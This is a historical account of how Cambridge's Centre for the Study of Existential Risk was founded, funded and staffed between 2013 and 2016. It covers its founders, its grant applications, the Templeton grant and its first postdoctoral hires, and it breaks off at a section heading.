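# How the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk Was Built, 2013–2016: Funding, First Researchers and First Research Programme

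## Who ran the centre before it had researchers

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) is a research centre at the University of Cambridge. It studies events that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, mainly those people might cause through artificial intelligence (AI), biotechnology, nuclear war or damage to the climate. The philosopher Huw Price founded it with the astronomer Martin Rees and the software engineer Jaan Tallinn, who had helped build Skype. They announced it in November 2012. The first researchers did not arrive until 2015, so for more than two years CSER consisted of a website, three busy founders, a list of eminent advisers and, from August 2013, a part-time manager on loan from Oxford.

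In this field, existential risks are those that threaten humanity's premature extinction or the permanent and drastic loss of its potential (Beckstead and Ord, 2014, *Managing Existential Risk from Emerging Technologies*). A global catastrophic risk is a risk of very great harm worldwide, whether or not humanity would recover. Extreme technological risk is CSER's own term for high-impact risks, including unlikely ones, from technological developments.

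Suppose a laboratory makes a flu virus more contagious to study it, and the virus escapes. The result is an existential catastrophe if nobody survives, or too few to restore civilisation, but only a global catastrophe if a billion people die and the survivors rebuild. The laboratory's work carries an extreme technological risk in either case, because technology created the danger. A pandemic of the same size that began in wild birds would not count as an extreme technological risk.

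### Three founders with other jobs

In the summer of 2011 Price, who was about to take up a chair at Cambridge, shared a taxi with Tallinn on the way to a conference dinner in Copenhagen. Price asked what Tallinn did these days. According to *Playing with Technological Dominoes* (Hebden, 2015), Tallinn answered that he spent much of his time trying to get people to take the risk from AI seriously. In *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen* (2013), Price recalled that Tallinn rated his chance of dying in an AI accident as high as that of dying from heart disease or cancer. Price was struck that somebody so successful in the computer industry should think so.

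Price later spoke to Rees, the Astronomer Royal, who had published a book on catastrophic risk, *Our Final Century*, in 2003. The two arranged for Tallinn to give a public lecture in Cambridge, and when the three met there they agreed to set up a centre. Price dates its existence, at least online, from the launch of its website in June 2012. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge makes headlines* (2012), refers to an earlier announcement, from April, according to which the centre's output would depend hugely on who the founders picked to run it.

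The centre was still a proposal at its public launch in November. The University of Cambridge announced that the three had come together "to propose a new centre", and named no staff or premises.

Price took the lead. He and Rees recruited academic advisers, dealt with the university, met funding bodies, wrote applications and spoke to the press. Tallinn provided the seed money and made connections of his own. He also helped to design the website, which the centre's manager thought was a poor use of his time and planned to cut back. Hebden writes that, under Rees's influence, CSER quickly took on synthetic biology, runaway climate change and geoengineering as well as AI.

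Price, Tallinn and Rees ranked the dangers differently, so the centre's broad remit suited them for different reasons. One contributor to the LessWrong thread noted that Price and Tallinn worried most about AI, while Rees put biological risks first and had offered bets on a biological disaster that would kill around a million people. Some years later, *Can AI escape our control and destroy us?* in Popular Science quoted Tallinn as saying that the other risks were "really just gateway drugs", which might draw people in before the danger from AI persuaded them to stay.

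None of the three founders could run the centre, because all of them had other full-time jobs and further commitments (Beckstead, 2014, *A conversation with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh on 24 April 2014*). A LessWrong reader had already complained that the organisers should simply give their own money or volunteer their time. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the centre's manager, replied in the comments under his progress report, *Update on establishment of Cambridge's Centre for Study of Existential Risk*, that they were doing both. But setting up a centre takes a great deal of legwork, he wrote, and founders who gave up their positions to do it would lose the influence and earning power that made them useful. He thought it better for someone like him to answer the general email account and fill in the forms while the founders made the connections that he could not. He also thought that a centre which won money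 from respected academic funders would look more reputable than one supported by its organisers.

This division of labour was reasonable, but progress depended on the legwork, and not much happened while nobody had the job of doing it. Ó hÉigeartaigh conceded in August 2013 that the first nine months had gone a little slowly.

### A host in Cambridge and a manager from Oxford

In August 2013 CSER gained a formal home at CRASSH, Cambridge's Centre for Research in the Arts, Social Sciences and Humanities. This gave the project a recognised place inside the university and some logistical help. By April 2014 one CRASSH administrator was spending only a small part of the working week on CSER. In September 2013 The Independent's *Stephen Hawking's on the team* described CSER as "a loose coalition of scholars" and quoted Rees as saying that the project was "still embryonic". Hebden found in April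 2015 that CSER did not yet exist as a physical place.

The manager came from the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), an older group at Oxford under the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Price had approached FHI soon after the November announcement to suggest joint funding bids. The first bid, submitted the following January with Bostrom as a named investigator, failed, but the collaboration continued. Under the arrangement of August 2013, Tallinn's seed money paid for part of Ó hÉigeartaigh's time so that FHI could hire part-time staff to cover for him.

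FHI therefore roughly recovered its costs, but its staff hoped for more than that. They valued the research that CSER might do, and they expected a prominent Cambridge centre to raise the standing of the whole field and academics as eminent as Rees and Price to reach policymakers and the public. But the loan also strained FHI. In April 2014 it had two academic or project managers, half an administrator and half a personal assistant to support sixteen researchers, associates and regular collaborators, and Ó hÉigeartaigh told Beckstead that it was already short of management and administrative capacity. In the same conversation he explained how each organisation could use more money. Beckstead, who was an FHI research fellow, warned readers that he was probably biased towards asking both organisations easy questions.

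### From acting manager to executive director

Ó hÉigeartaigh had trained as a geneticist, taking a degree in human genetics and a diploma in statistics in Dublin, then a doctorate in genome evolution, for which he wrote software that finds genes other researchers have missed. In September 2011, some months before he received the doctorate, he was hired to manage a research programme on the impacts of future technology. The programme shared its director and premises with FHI. By September 2013 he was FHI's senior academic manager, in effect a deputy director. In his *Curriculum Vitae*, he credits himself with taking the institute from five full-time staff to sixteen and more than doubling its budget.

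In August 2013 he became CSER's acting manager, a part-time role he expected to fill for six to twelve months. In spring 2014 he was increasing his time at CSER from 30% to 80%, leaving one day a week for FHI, after a further donation paid for the extra days and a move to Cambridge. He took the title of executive director in October 2014. His FHI post ended in April 2015, and he appears to have worked full-time for CSER from then on.

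The published dates for these events conflict. Hebden writes that he came on board in November 2012. That is too early if he means a job, because in the LessWrong thread of that month he introduced himself as FHI's project manager, wrote that he was "not involved officially with CSER", and added that nobody worked there yet. He also said he was in touch with the founders, and Price approached FHI at about this time, so Hebden is probably dating his involvement from the first contact. Ó hÉigeartaigh writes that he began working to establish CSER in 2013.

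The later dates are easier to reconcile, because October 2014 is when Ó hÉigeartaigh took a title and April 2015 is when he joined the university's payroll. *Existential Risk*, a University of Cambridge submission to a national assessment of research, gives the April date as the start of his employment there. A Cambridge Forum for Sustainability and the Environment directory entry, *Dr Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh*, lists him as executive director of CSER and academic manager at FHI at the same time. On these dates, he managed CSER for about twenty months before Cambridge employed him.

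Most of his work was raising money, by writing grant applications and courting donors. He also produced newsletters, looked after the website and dealt with the university's bureaucracy. Later he recruited the research team, and CRASSH also credits him with developing the research vision with the founders. He says the bids and appeals he led from January 2013 totalled more than £6 million, a figure that covers all his fundraising, not just CSER's. He talked to governments too, and lists British, German, Swiss, Singaporean and American officials among those who consulted him.

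Price was CSER's academic director, the title given in the Berggruen Institute's *Huw Price*, and held the post alongside his chair. He was the research programme's senior scholar, set its intellectual direction, and vouched for it to funders and colleagues in a way that a manager three years out of a genetics doctorate could not. The plan in April 2014 had been to hire a full-time director once CSER received a large enough grant. Ó hÉigeartaigh expected the right person to be hard to find and thought that Price could fill the gap for three years. In practice, the two men divided the post.

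### What a centre without researchers could do

CSER's two priorities in early 2014 were to raise enough money to start research and to widen its network of research groups, officials and advisers. Public events served both purposes and needed no research staff. On 26 February 2014 the three founders gave the centre's inaugural lecture, on surviving the 21st century, in Cambridge's Lady Mitchell Hall. More than 300 students, professors and members of the public attended (CSER, 2014). The local branches of 80,000 Hours and Giving What We Can, two effective altruism organisations, co-hosted the lecture, and CRASSH helped to organise and record it.

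The meeting with German officials that September was more ambitious. According to Hebden, the German government's scientific attaché had approached CSER in October 2013. Price, writing for Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy (CSaP), gives much of the credit to the British Foreign Office's science network, which he reached through a CSaP visiting fellow. The German Federal Foreign Office and the ministries for science and defence hosted the one-day workshop in Berlin on 19 September. CSER (2014) announced ten speakers for its side, including the three founders, as well as Bostrom and Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher from Berkeley. They were to meet people from the Max Planck Society, the Robert Koch Institute and other German research bodies to discuss AI, biotechnology, research on pathogens, and methods for analysing unlikely but very damaging events.

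The ten were founders, advisers and academics with posts elsewhere, plus the manager. The German government paid for the workshop and for the German participants' travel, and Paul Crowley, a software engineer, paid for the CSER academics' flights and rooms. CSER acknowledged that the event could not have taken place without him. The workshop led to two more before the end of the year, one on managing risk in biotechnology and one, which Volkswagen hosted, on research into flu transmission.

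Price and Ó hÉigeartaigh also contributed a one-page case study to Beckstead and Ord's chapter in the evidence volume of the UK Government Chief Scientific Adviser's annual report for 2014. It covers geoengineering, the deliberate use of technology to alter the planet's climate. Planes might spray sulphate aerosols into the high atmosphere to cool the Earth, or ships might seed the ocean with iron so that plankton take up more carbon dioxide. Both techniques are almost feasible, but nobody can predict their long-term effects well.

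Price and Ó hÉigeartaigh used the example of geoengineering to show why such risks are difficult for policymakers. The technology may do a lot of good, with a small chance of catastrophe that is hard to estimate. It acts on the whole planet, so a failure would affect everyone. Stopping may be dangerous, since temperatures could jump if the spraying ended suddenly. One country, or even one rich individual, could go ahead alone. Once the option exists, doing nothing is also a decision. They granted that geoengineering is unusual in that leaving it unused is a feasible default, while commercial pressure drives other risky technologies forward.

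CSER got a hearing in Whitehall, but the response was fairly cool. The volume carries a notice that its contents are not government policy. In the main report, *Innovation*, Walport and Craig (2014) accept that officials must constantly scan the horizon for harmful consequences of new technologies. But Mark Walport, the Chief Scientific Adviser, and his co-author also tell readers to be careful of the "Pandora's box" argument, that a new technology might set off unforeseen consequences and so endanger the human race. They write that the box was opened when early humans discovered fire. Price had used the same image for advanced AI in the university's announcement two years before.

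### The advisers and the problem of "flakiness"

The advisory board was the most visible part of the centre. It included the physicist Stephen Hawking, the geneticist George Church, the philosopher David Chalmers and the statistician David Spiegelhalter. Price told Hebden that he and his colleagues had deliberately chosen extremely well-respected people "to counter any perception of flakiness". He had argued at the launch that if some of these risks are real, it is an additional danger that they sound like science fiction, because serious researchers then leave them alone.

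He had grounds for concern. A contributor to the LessWrong thread went through sixteen news stories about the launch and found that eleven mentioned the *Terminator* films in the text and eight included a picture from them. Only the *New Scientist* story had neither a *Terminator* picture nor a reference to Arnold Schwarzenegger or HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

By April 2015 Price thought the plan was working. He told Hebden that AI risk had become much more of a mainstream topic than two years earlier, "and that's partly thanks to CSER". Attitudes had changed, and Hebden mentions the founders of DeepMind and members of IBM's Watson team among those who had recently voiced concern. CSER's contribution to this change is much harder to establish. Its launch drew wide coverage, and its advisers lent the subject their respected names, but its best-documented work of 2014 was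 only partly about AI. The government case study was about geoengineering, and Price said the centre's European contacts seemed particularly interested in biological risks.

Others were working towards the same goals, and some claimed the same credit. The list of FHI's achievements that Ó hÉigeartaigh gave Beckstead included raising awareness of AI risk in universities and industry, getting Stuart Russell involved, and helping to make existential risk a legitimate subject. Bostrom's book on superintelligence was then about to appear. The Future of Life Institute, a Boston organisation that works on the same dangers, began in 2014, and Elon Musk gave it $10 million the next year. The University of Cambridge later counted the institute among the bodies CSER had influenced, citing testimony from the institute's president. But Tallinn co-founded both organisations, according to CSER's *Jaan Tallinn*,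 so it is hard to separate their contributions to the subject.

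## How the research was paid for

In January 2013, CSER and FHI applied jointly to the European Research Council, which funds academic research for the European Union. This was CSER's first request for funding and its largest. The grant would have paid for the centre's whole first research programme, a five-year project called "A New Science of Existential Risk". The investigators were Price, Rees, Bostrom and Partha Dasgupta, a Cambridge economist who works on sustainability and what people owe to later generations. Ó hÉigeartaigh, in *Update on the establishment of Cambridge's Centre for Study of Existential Risk* (2013), described the bid as a chance to bring in leading academics such as Dasgupta.

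The bid got through the first two rounds. In August 2013 Ó hÉigeartaigh expected a final decision at the end of the year and, if it was favourable, a full research team the following spring. The council turned the project down in the last round. He told LessWrong readers that the reviewers had ranked it very highly, but that it had always been a long shot because CSER wanted a lot of money for work outside the traditional academic disciplines. A bid that autumn to the Arts and Humanities Research Council, a British public funder, was also rejected. Ó hÉigeartaigh hoped to reuse the material in applications to private foundations.

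This explanation is plausible, but it comes from the applicant, and the size of the request may have mattered as much as the novelty of the subject. In April 2014 he told Beckstead that the work in a large recent application, almost certainly this one, would cost about £5 million. The funder that eventually agreed to pay for CSER's main project committed little more than a third of that. The rejection also delayed the centre by about eighteen months. According to CSER's *About us*, its first postdocs (researchers with doctorates, employed on fixed-term contracts) started in September 2015.

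### Living on donations

In the meantime the centre depended on private donors. Tallinn had given £60,000, and by April 2014 CSER had spent some of it on part of Ó hÉigeartaigh's time, travel for the senior academics, the website, workshops and a little administration. A further donation of £24,000 had brought Ó hÉigeartaigh to Cambridge. CSER also had a promise of £50,000 a year, which it expected to last for three years.

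Early that year CSER thanked two new sponsors. Matt Wage worked in finance and gave to the causes he judged most important from his research. Victoria Elenowitz ran an angel investment fund in New York and had worked with Cambridge's Development Office. One of them may have given the £24,000 or made the pledge, but neither CSER's announcement nor Beckstead's notes match the names to the sums.

Beckstead wanted to know how much more money CSER could use, so he asked what it would do with three different amounts.

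| Additional funding | What CSER would do with it |
|---|---|
| £60,000–£100,000 | Add £20,000 a year to the £50,000 pledge to employ one postdoc; hire an assistant project manager for a year (£25,000–£35,000); spend £10,000–£20,000 a year on workshops, events and travel |
| £1.5–2 million | Employ a full-time director, four postdocs and a half-time administrator for three years |
| About £5 million | Carry out the programme in the large bid, with a full-time director, eight or nine postdocs, a project manager and an administrator |

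Ó hÉigeartaigh thought the centre needed something close to the middle amount to get started. He thought a single postdoc working for a few years would be a less exciting test of the idea. With the largest amount, he expected some trouble finding the last four or five postdocs.

Donations too small to employ anyone could also help CSER secure a bigger grant. One foundation that had expressed interest usually paid for only half of a project. If it agreed, CSER could put its seed money and donations towards the other half of the first year's costs. Ó hÉigeartaigh thought that this might be the most direct route to a full launch.

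CSER was also preparing a £1.5 million application to a major foundation, which it planned to submit in late May. It expected an answer in November 2014. Beckstead does not name the foundation. The grant CSER received in 2015 was of similar size, but that is not enough to identify the foundation.

### Whether the founders should have paid

The LessWrong reader who wanted the founders to contribute their own money or time also complained that organisations in this field fought more for funds than against the risks. In his view, the most notable work had appeared without any visible funding, such as the articles of Bostrom and of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI.

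Ó hÉigeartaigh replied that Bostrom's work did have visible funding, from the Oxford Martin School. He said that Price and Rees were not rich enough to pay for a research centre, and that Tallinn was already supporting FHI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (a Californian group that works on AI risk) and others as well as CSER. He added that any new research centre has to spend much of its time raising money. In 2015 he told Hebden it was a misconception that if famous people set up a centre, "the University just gives you money".

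The reply settles the matter for Price and Rees, but less conclusively for Tallinn, who evidently had money to give and chose to spread it around. His £60,000 would not have paid for one researcher for a year at FHI once travel and support costs were included. Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument about reputation gave Tallinn a reason to spread his money, but that argument rested mainly on respected academic funders. The two that CSER is known to have approached both said no, and the largest grant came from a charitable foundation.

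### The Templeton grant

The Templeton World Charity Foundation, one of the charities that the investor John Templeton founded, awarded the University of Cambridge $2,744,668 for a project with Price as its director. The project ran from 1 October 2015 to 30 September 2018. The foundation filed the grant under "Other Charitable Purposes", which suggests that CSER's subject fitted the foundation's usual categories as poorly as it had fitted the research councils'.

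*Managing Extreme Technological Risk*, the Templeton World Charity Foundation's public summary of the project, starts with the familiar dangers of asteroids, which have always threatened humanity, and nuclear weapons, which have done so for decades. Newer technologies might put the power to do catastrophic harm into very few hands or, in the case of AI, take it out of human hands altogether. Scientists have paid these risks little attention, so nobody can yet judge their size well. But the need to manage them is likely to last as technology becomes more powerful, so it is worth learning to manage the whole class of risks.

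The project would begin with a preliminary model of the components that this work needs. The researchers would then put some of those components into practice and use the successes and failures to improve the model. One of the project's strands was horizon scanning, a structured search for developments that may matter later but get little attention now. If the experts in a scan listed only dangers that everybody already worries about, for example, the researchers could change how they chose the experts or phrased the questions. CSER's *Horizon-scanning and Foresight Research Associate* (2018) sought somebody to lead at least one more scan, building on the centre's earlier ones.

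This is a sensible way to start on a subject with few established methods. A team can find out within three years whether a scan produces useful ideas or whether scientists take up the team's advice, but it can hardly tell whether either has made a catastrophe less likely, because such catastrophes are rare and most have never happened.

CSER promised to produce scientific papers and practical results, such as best practices for reducing extreme technological risks, and to greatly expand the community of scholars, technologists and policymakers who knew about the task. It hoped to substantially reduce the long-term risk that humanity would be "wiped out by its own technological success". The summary sets no target for the number of papers and does not commit the project to any particular technology. Price and his colleagues therefore had a great deal of freedom, but it would be hard for an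 outsider to judge afterwards whether they had delivered what they promised.

### The other grants

Ó hÉigeartaigh lists the Templeton grant on his CV at £1.8 million, which matches the dollar figure at the exchange rate of the time. He also lists £0.8 million for Towards a Science of Extreme Technological Risk, a complementary two-year project, and £0.3 million for Extreme Technological Risk and the Global Environment. The three total £2.9 million, about 62% of it from the Templeton grant. This total excludes a £1 million grant for AI policy that CSER shared with Oxford.

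The funding of the two smaller projects is less clear. Ó hÉigeartaigh attributes the £0.8 million only to "combined funding sources", and CSER (2015) named no funder when it advertised up to four posts on the project in March. Hebden reported the next month that grants and individual donors had provided enough money for three postdocs. She was probably describing this project, because the Templeton money had not yet arrived. If so, individual donors met some of the cost. The £0.8 million may also include the £50,000 pledge, since CSER had meant to spend it on a postdoc within a larger project.

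Ó hÉigeartaigh also does not name a funder for the environmental project on his CV or in *Environmental risk postdoctoral research position at CSER*, his notice for the centre's first post in that area. One possibility is the Grantham Foundation for the Protection of the Environment, which CSER thanked in a later announcement, *Fundraising Success*, along with the Hauser-Raspe Foundation, the Blavatnik Family Foundation and several others. But the announcement covers the centre's funders in general and does not connect any of them with the projects of 2015.

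### How far £1.8 million would go

Spread over three years, the £1.8 million grant comes to £600,000 a year. In 2014 FHI estimated that a researcher cost about £77,000 a year, including travel, conferences and a share of administrators' and supervisors' time. At that rate the grant would have paid for nearly eight researchers. Without those extras, FHI's figure was about £55,000, which covered salary, pension, national insurance, office rent and bare essentials. At this lower rate the grant would have paid for almost eleven.

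Both estimates are probably too high. They are based on Oxford's costs from a year and a half before the grant began. Those costs exclude the much higher overheads that Oxford charged on research council grants but usually waived for philanthropic ones. A project also has fixed costs, and a director costs more than a postdoc.

CSER's plan from April 2014 is a better guide. The centre expected £1.5–2 million to pay for five and a half posts over three years, or roughly £90,000 to £120,000 per post each year. Only four of those posts were for postdocs. The centre had eight researchers by August 2016, but it could draw on all its grants to pay them.

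### What the grants left out

In CSER's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk Update* (2016), Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that most of the grants did not allow CSER to hire operations staff, meaning people to manage projects, raise money, handle communications and do administration. He thought CSER was much shorter of such staff than similar organisations were. Two years earlier he had wanted about £30,000 for an assistant project manager, because the centre was missing opportunities for lack of time. CSER had since won £2.9 million for research but still had trouble paying for such help. In the same update he apologised to the effective altruism community for a year of poor communication, which he put down to an exceptionally heavy workload.

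Money without conditions was therefore more valuable to CSER than the same amount of restricted funding. The centre could use it to organise a workshop at short notice, support a promising doctoral student, hire a good researcher who happened to be available, or offer a contribution that made a larger grant more likely. FHI's experience suggests that it could also keep researchers employed between grants. FHI had run down its reserves to keep two researchers on during such gaps, which came up quite often.

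The whole centre faced a gap of this kind. By the summer of 2016, CSER had committed all its grant money. It could pay for most of its planned work until the middle of 2018, but without new grants its funding would end in September 2018, along with the Templeton project. That would be only three years after its first postdocs started, in September 2015. Ó hÉigeartaigh planned to spend the last two of those years looking for funds for the period after 2018, rather than expanding the centre much further.

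### After September 2018

CSER continued after the Templeton grant was due to end. In 2018 it advertised for a horizon-scanning researcher, with applications closing on 16 September, two weeks before the grant's end date, and promised "strong prospects for future expansion". It must have had money for at least some months more, from either an extension or another funder.

A more lasting solution was a five-year grant from the Isaac Newton Trust, which supports research at Cambridge. Philanthropists and foundations added matching funds. Together with other new grants and renewals, this money was to pay for CSER's research from 2019 to 2024. CSER's directors wrote that the centre had changed from a "start-up" group into an established part of the university.

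The Templeton World Charity Foundation also returned to fund a second project, which Rees directed from December 2019 to November 2022. The foundation's *A Science of Global Risk* describes this project as building on the success of the "pilot project" of 2015–2018. Ó hÉigeartaigh had already used the phrase "pilot phase" in 2014 for what CSER would do with £1.5–2 million, so the label did not downgrade the earlier work in hindsight. The foundation does not explain how it judged the pilot a success, but its decision to pay for a successor is reasonable evidence that it was satisfied.

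The second project covered global risks as a class, including pandemics, biodiversity loss and the malicious use of AI. Its three strands were forecasting risks and modelling the connections between them, designing practical policies, and widening the group of people who would use the results. Its promised outputs were a little more definite than before and included two books. By early 2020 the centre had filled three posts for it, according to CSER's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk Four Month Report* (2020).

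In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn had also co-founded, gave CSER money for a five-year director's post. The institute's *University of Cambridge* (2023) records a $1 million grant to CSER and says the institute's support made the appointment possible. Matthew Connelly, a historian from Columbia University, took up the post that July, but by November 2024 he was leaving for another job at Columbia.

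CSER advertised for a successor to serve for only one year. According to CSER's *Director (Fixed term)* (2024), the centre would use the year to make the case for a permanent post, which depended on the success of its new master's degree in global risk and resilience. The new director's duties included raising money and securing the centre's "longevity" within the university. S. M. Amadae, a political scientist from the University of Helsinki, took over in March 2025, according to the Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Sonja Amadae*. The institute, which Cambridge launched in 2023, now houses CSER and two centres that work on AI.

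CSER was still recruiting in 2026, on fixed-term contracts. One post, the University of Cambridge's *Assistant Professor in Global Risk and Resilience*, combined research with teaching on the master's degree. Another was on a programme that helps civil servants find research, with money from UK Research and Innovation, the national research funder. The Grantham Foundation was funding a third, in environmental risk, until 30 September 2028.

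## How hiring set the first research priorities

CSER settled much of its early research agenda by deciding which postdocs to hire. It recruited in two main rounds in 2015. In the spring it invited applicants to propose their own projects, and in the autumn it looked for people to fill four posts it had already defined for the Templeton project.

### General methods before particular dangers

In *Postdoctoral researcher*, an April 2015 advertisement aimed at philosophers, CSER divided its research into two strands. One was to develop a general method for identifying, assessing and reducing extreme technological risks, whatever the technology. The other was to study particular risks, probably starting with AI, synthetic biology, geoengineering, virus research, biodiversity loss and systemic risks, in which a failure in one part of a system spreads to the rest.

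The spring posts belonged to Towards a Science of Extreme Technological Risk, which CSER linked mainly to the first strand. CSER expected to use the general methods later, in projects on specific technologies. A good procedure for asking experts about new dangers, for example, should work for viruses as well as for AI. The senior academics who were ready to lead projects were an economist, a conservation biologist and a specialist in science policy. None of them worked mainly on AI or viruses, which was probably another reason to start with general methods.

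### Spring 2015: an open call

Ó hÉigeartaigh told LessWrong readers in *Postdoctoral research positions at CSER (Cambridge, UK)* that the centre would hire up to four postdocs and had three projects ready to start.

Dasgupta's project was about cost-benefit analysis, the standard way of deciding whether a policy's benefits justify its costs. Economists usually give future costs and benefits less weight than present ones. At a discount rate of 3% a year, harm done two hundred years from now counts for less than a three-hundredth of the same harm today, so the loss of all later generations can look minor. The postdoc was to examine the limits of this method, develop a version better suited to extreme risks, and assess how important reducing those risks is compared with other global priorities.

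William Sutherland, a Cambridge conservation biologist, would lead the project on horizon scanning. Its postdoc was to improve the existing techniques and find out how scanning for extreme technological risks differs from scanning for other purposes. Robert Doubleday of the Centre for Science and Policy would lead the third project with Rees, on how to make developers of powerful technologies more aware of the risks without discouraging innovation. Rees also sent a notice of the posts to the Long Now Foundation, a Californian organisation that promotes long-term thinking. This version added a fourth project, on policy and governance.

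Instead of choosing one of these, applicants could propose their own project in up to 1,500 words. CSER would judge mainly how well the candidate and the proposal suited its broad aims. Some of its money for postdocs came with few conditions, and Ó hÉigeartaigh wanted to use it to find people and ideas that the centre had not thought of. He still expected most of that year's hires to join the ready-made projects. He wrote that later calls would be much narrower because the centre would need particular people for particular grants.

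### The objection that the call was too vague

A LessWrong commenter called leplen read the advertisement, the website and the biographies of the people involved, and still could not tell whom CSER was looking for. Leplen also did not know which fields counted as relevant, where the postdocs would publish, or what jobs they could get two years later.

Leplen had no objection to the ready-made projects, where a postdoc would work for one professor in one discipline and could get a fair idea of the job by reading half a dozen of the professor's abstracts. Leplen's concern was for other postdocs, who might find that an interdisciplinary centre had no expert in their field. Nobody would then be well placed to supervise their work, and they might end up helping with other people's projects or having to invent a new line of research alone. Applicants to an older centre can guess which is more likely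 from its publications, but CSER was too new for that. Leplen did not want to write a three-page proposal that left its readers wondering why somebody from that field had applied.

Asked about fields and careers, Price said he did not want to list the relevant disciplines, because some applicants would have ideas that had not occurred to CSER. He expected the postdocs to publish mainly in journals in their home fields, which would spread awareness of the risks there. He also expected most of them to go on to careers in those fields.

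Ó hÉigeartaigh said that the centre would arrange supervision case by case. He gave the example of a candidate who, the year before, had wanted to model the extreme risks of sulphate geoengineering and study its social and policy problems. CSER could supervise only the second part, so a climate specialist agreed to advise the candidate and host him for a while in Germany. A computer scientist might similarly split the week between CSER and a technical group. If the centre could not find a way to support somebody, Ó hÉigeartaigh said, that might be a good reason not to go ahead. He offered to read half-page outlines before people committed to a full application.

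Leplen wrote that the posts now sounded much more attractive. But the reply on supervision described intentions more than a working system. The geoengineering arrangement never took effect because the funder rejected the proposal. In the same thread, a casual helper at CSER admitted that future advertisements should be more specific, and the ones published that autumn were more specific.

### Where the best applicants came from

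Ó hÉigeartaigh estimated that the ten best applicants in the spring round came in roughly equal numbers from the existential risk community, ordinary academic channels such as job boards and emails to university departments, and specialist networks outside the field. He had worked hard to reach the specialist networks, writing to small research centres and individual authors in areas such as foresight, security and international relations, asking whom they would recommend, and then writing to those people too.

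One such chain began with Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, and others who work on expert judgement. They referred Ó hÉigeartaigh to members of the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting research programme, who referred him to further centres. He eventually reached the director of the Centre of Excellence for Biosecurity Risk Analysis in Australia, whom he had not heard of, and received a very good application from someone at the centre. The applicant was almost certainly Bonnie Wintle, since CSER hired her from there.

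He thought everyone CSER hired in this round was new to existential risk, even though about a third of the best applicants already belonged to that community. This suited a centre that wanted to bring in other disciplines and make its name inside a traditional university. But he would not conclude that the field had enough talent. The top candidates were good enough this time, but there could have been more of them, and both CSER and FHI were about to hire again. He also doubted he would have time to recruit so heavily in future.

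### Autumn 2015: posts with set questions

In October, CSER announced the second round, which covered three research posts and a project manager, all on the Templeton project. Applications were due by 12 November. Two of the research posts were for revised versions of projects from the spring, which suggests that the open call had not filled the original posts.

The first of these was Dasgupta's project, now called the evaluation of extreme technological risk. CSER's *Research Associate (Fixed Term)* kept the questions about cost-benefit analysis and global priorities. It also added several questions from moral philosophy about how people today should count the interests of those who may never be born, how much it is worth paying to remove a tiny chance of an enormous loss, and how to decide when unsure which moral theory is right.

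CSER's *Four new positions at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk* (2015) also returned to responsible innovation. The researcher in this area would study what earlier attempts to govern technologies can teach, and what different kinds of regulation can do for technologies that might transform society.

The new post on extreme risk and the culture of science started from the hypothesis that scientists' habits are in some ways badly suited to managing extreme risks over the long term. The researcher was to ask whether some "tweaking" of scientific practice would help. One topic was inductive risk, the problem of how much evidence to demand when one mistake would do far more harm than the opposite mistake. For example, if biologists wrongly conclude that an altered virus cannot spread between people, the result could be a pandemic, whereas wrongly concluding that it can would only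 lead to unnecessary precautions. Scientists who ask for the same standard of proof in both directions may therefore be too slow to warn of a danger. The researcher would also study the precautionary principle and the case for encouraging a wider variety of approaches in science.

### Who came, and when

The two rounds and a separate search for an environmental researcher produced eight appointments.

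| Researcher | Start | Background | First subject at CSER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shahar Avin | September 2015 | Philosophy of science, software engineering | Classifying global catastrophic risks |
| Yang Liu | October 2015 | Philosophy, logic and probability | Decision theory for advanced AI |
| Catherine Rhodes | January 2016 | International relations, governance of biotechnology | Biological risk and project management |
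| Bonnie Wintle | February 2016 (planned) | Ecology, expert judgement | Horizon scanning |
| SJ Beard (then Simon) | April 2016 | Moral philosophy | Population ethics and alternatives to cost-benefit analysis |
| Adrian Currie | June 2016 | Philosophy of science | Extreme risk and the culture of science |
| Julius Weitzdörfer | 2016 | Law | Responsible innovation |
| Tatsuya Amano | September 2016 (planned) | Ecology and conservation | Catastrophic changes in ecosystems |

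The open call left the centre's agenda more open than Ó hÉigeartaigh had predicted. Avin, Liu and Wintle came through it, and only Wintle clearly took a ready-made project. She worked under Sutherland, according to CSER's *Bonnie Wintle*, and had written her doctoral thesis on improving expert judgement in environmental decisions. Liu took up decision theory, the study of how to choose rationally, which interested Price but was not among the advertised projects. Avin came from Google and had a Cambridge doctorate on how governments should share out research money. In October 2015 he was still developing several possible projects and planned to settle them after a visit to FHI. leplen had worried about this sort of open-ended start, but Avin was leading a group project by the following summer.

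The autumn appointments closely matched the advertised posts. Beard had a doctorate in moral philosophy from the London School of Economics and had then worked on population ethics at Oxford, according to CRASSH's *Simon Beard*. Beard also had experience of British politics, and recalls in CSER's *SJ Beard, Academic Programme Manager and Senior Research Associate* coming to existential risk "somewhat by accident". Weitzdörfer, a specialist in disaster and nuclear law, worked on responsible innovation under Rees, according to CSER's *Julius Weitzdorfer*.

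Currie had studied how geologists, palaeontologists and archaeologists learn about the past from thin evidence, according to CRASSH's *Adrian Currie*. This was useful preparation for a subject in which the worst events have never happened. Amano had been doing conservation research in Cambridge since 2011. CRASSH's *Tatsuya Amano* describes his task as estimating the likelihood of catastrophic shifts in ecosystems, using statistical models that combine data with expert knowledge.

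Nearly everyone arrived later than planned. In April 2015 Hebden reported that three postdocs would be in place by the summer. Avin came in September and Liu in October, but CSER did not expect Wintle until February 2016. The autumn posts were supposed to start in January 2016 or as soon as possible afterwards. According to the University of Cambridge, Rhodes started in January, Beard in April and Currie in June. Such delays are ordinary in academic hiring, but the Templeton money for the posts ran only until September 2018, so Currie had a little over two years for a project meant to last three.

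In its summer 2016 update, CSER said that it had grown from one researcher to eight between September 2015 and August 2016. The first researcher must be Avin, so the count leaves out the two directors, Price and Ó hÉigeartaigh, whom the update also lists. Only seven of the postdocs listed had started, so CSER probably included Amano, who arrived in September. Either way, it had fewer than the nine or ten postdocs it had been aiming for.

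### Why there were so many philosophers

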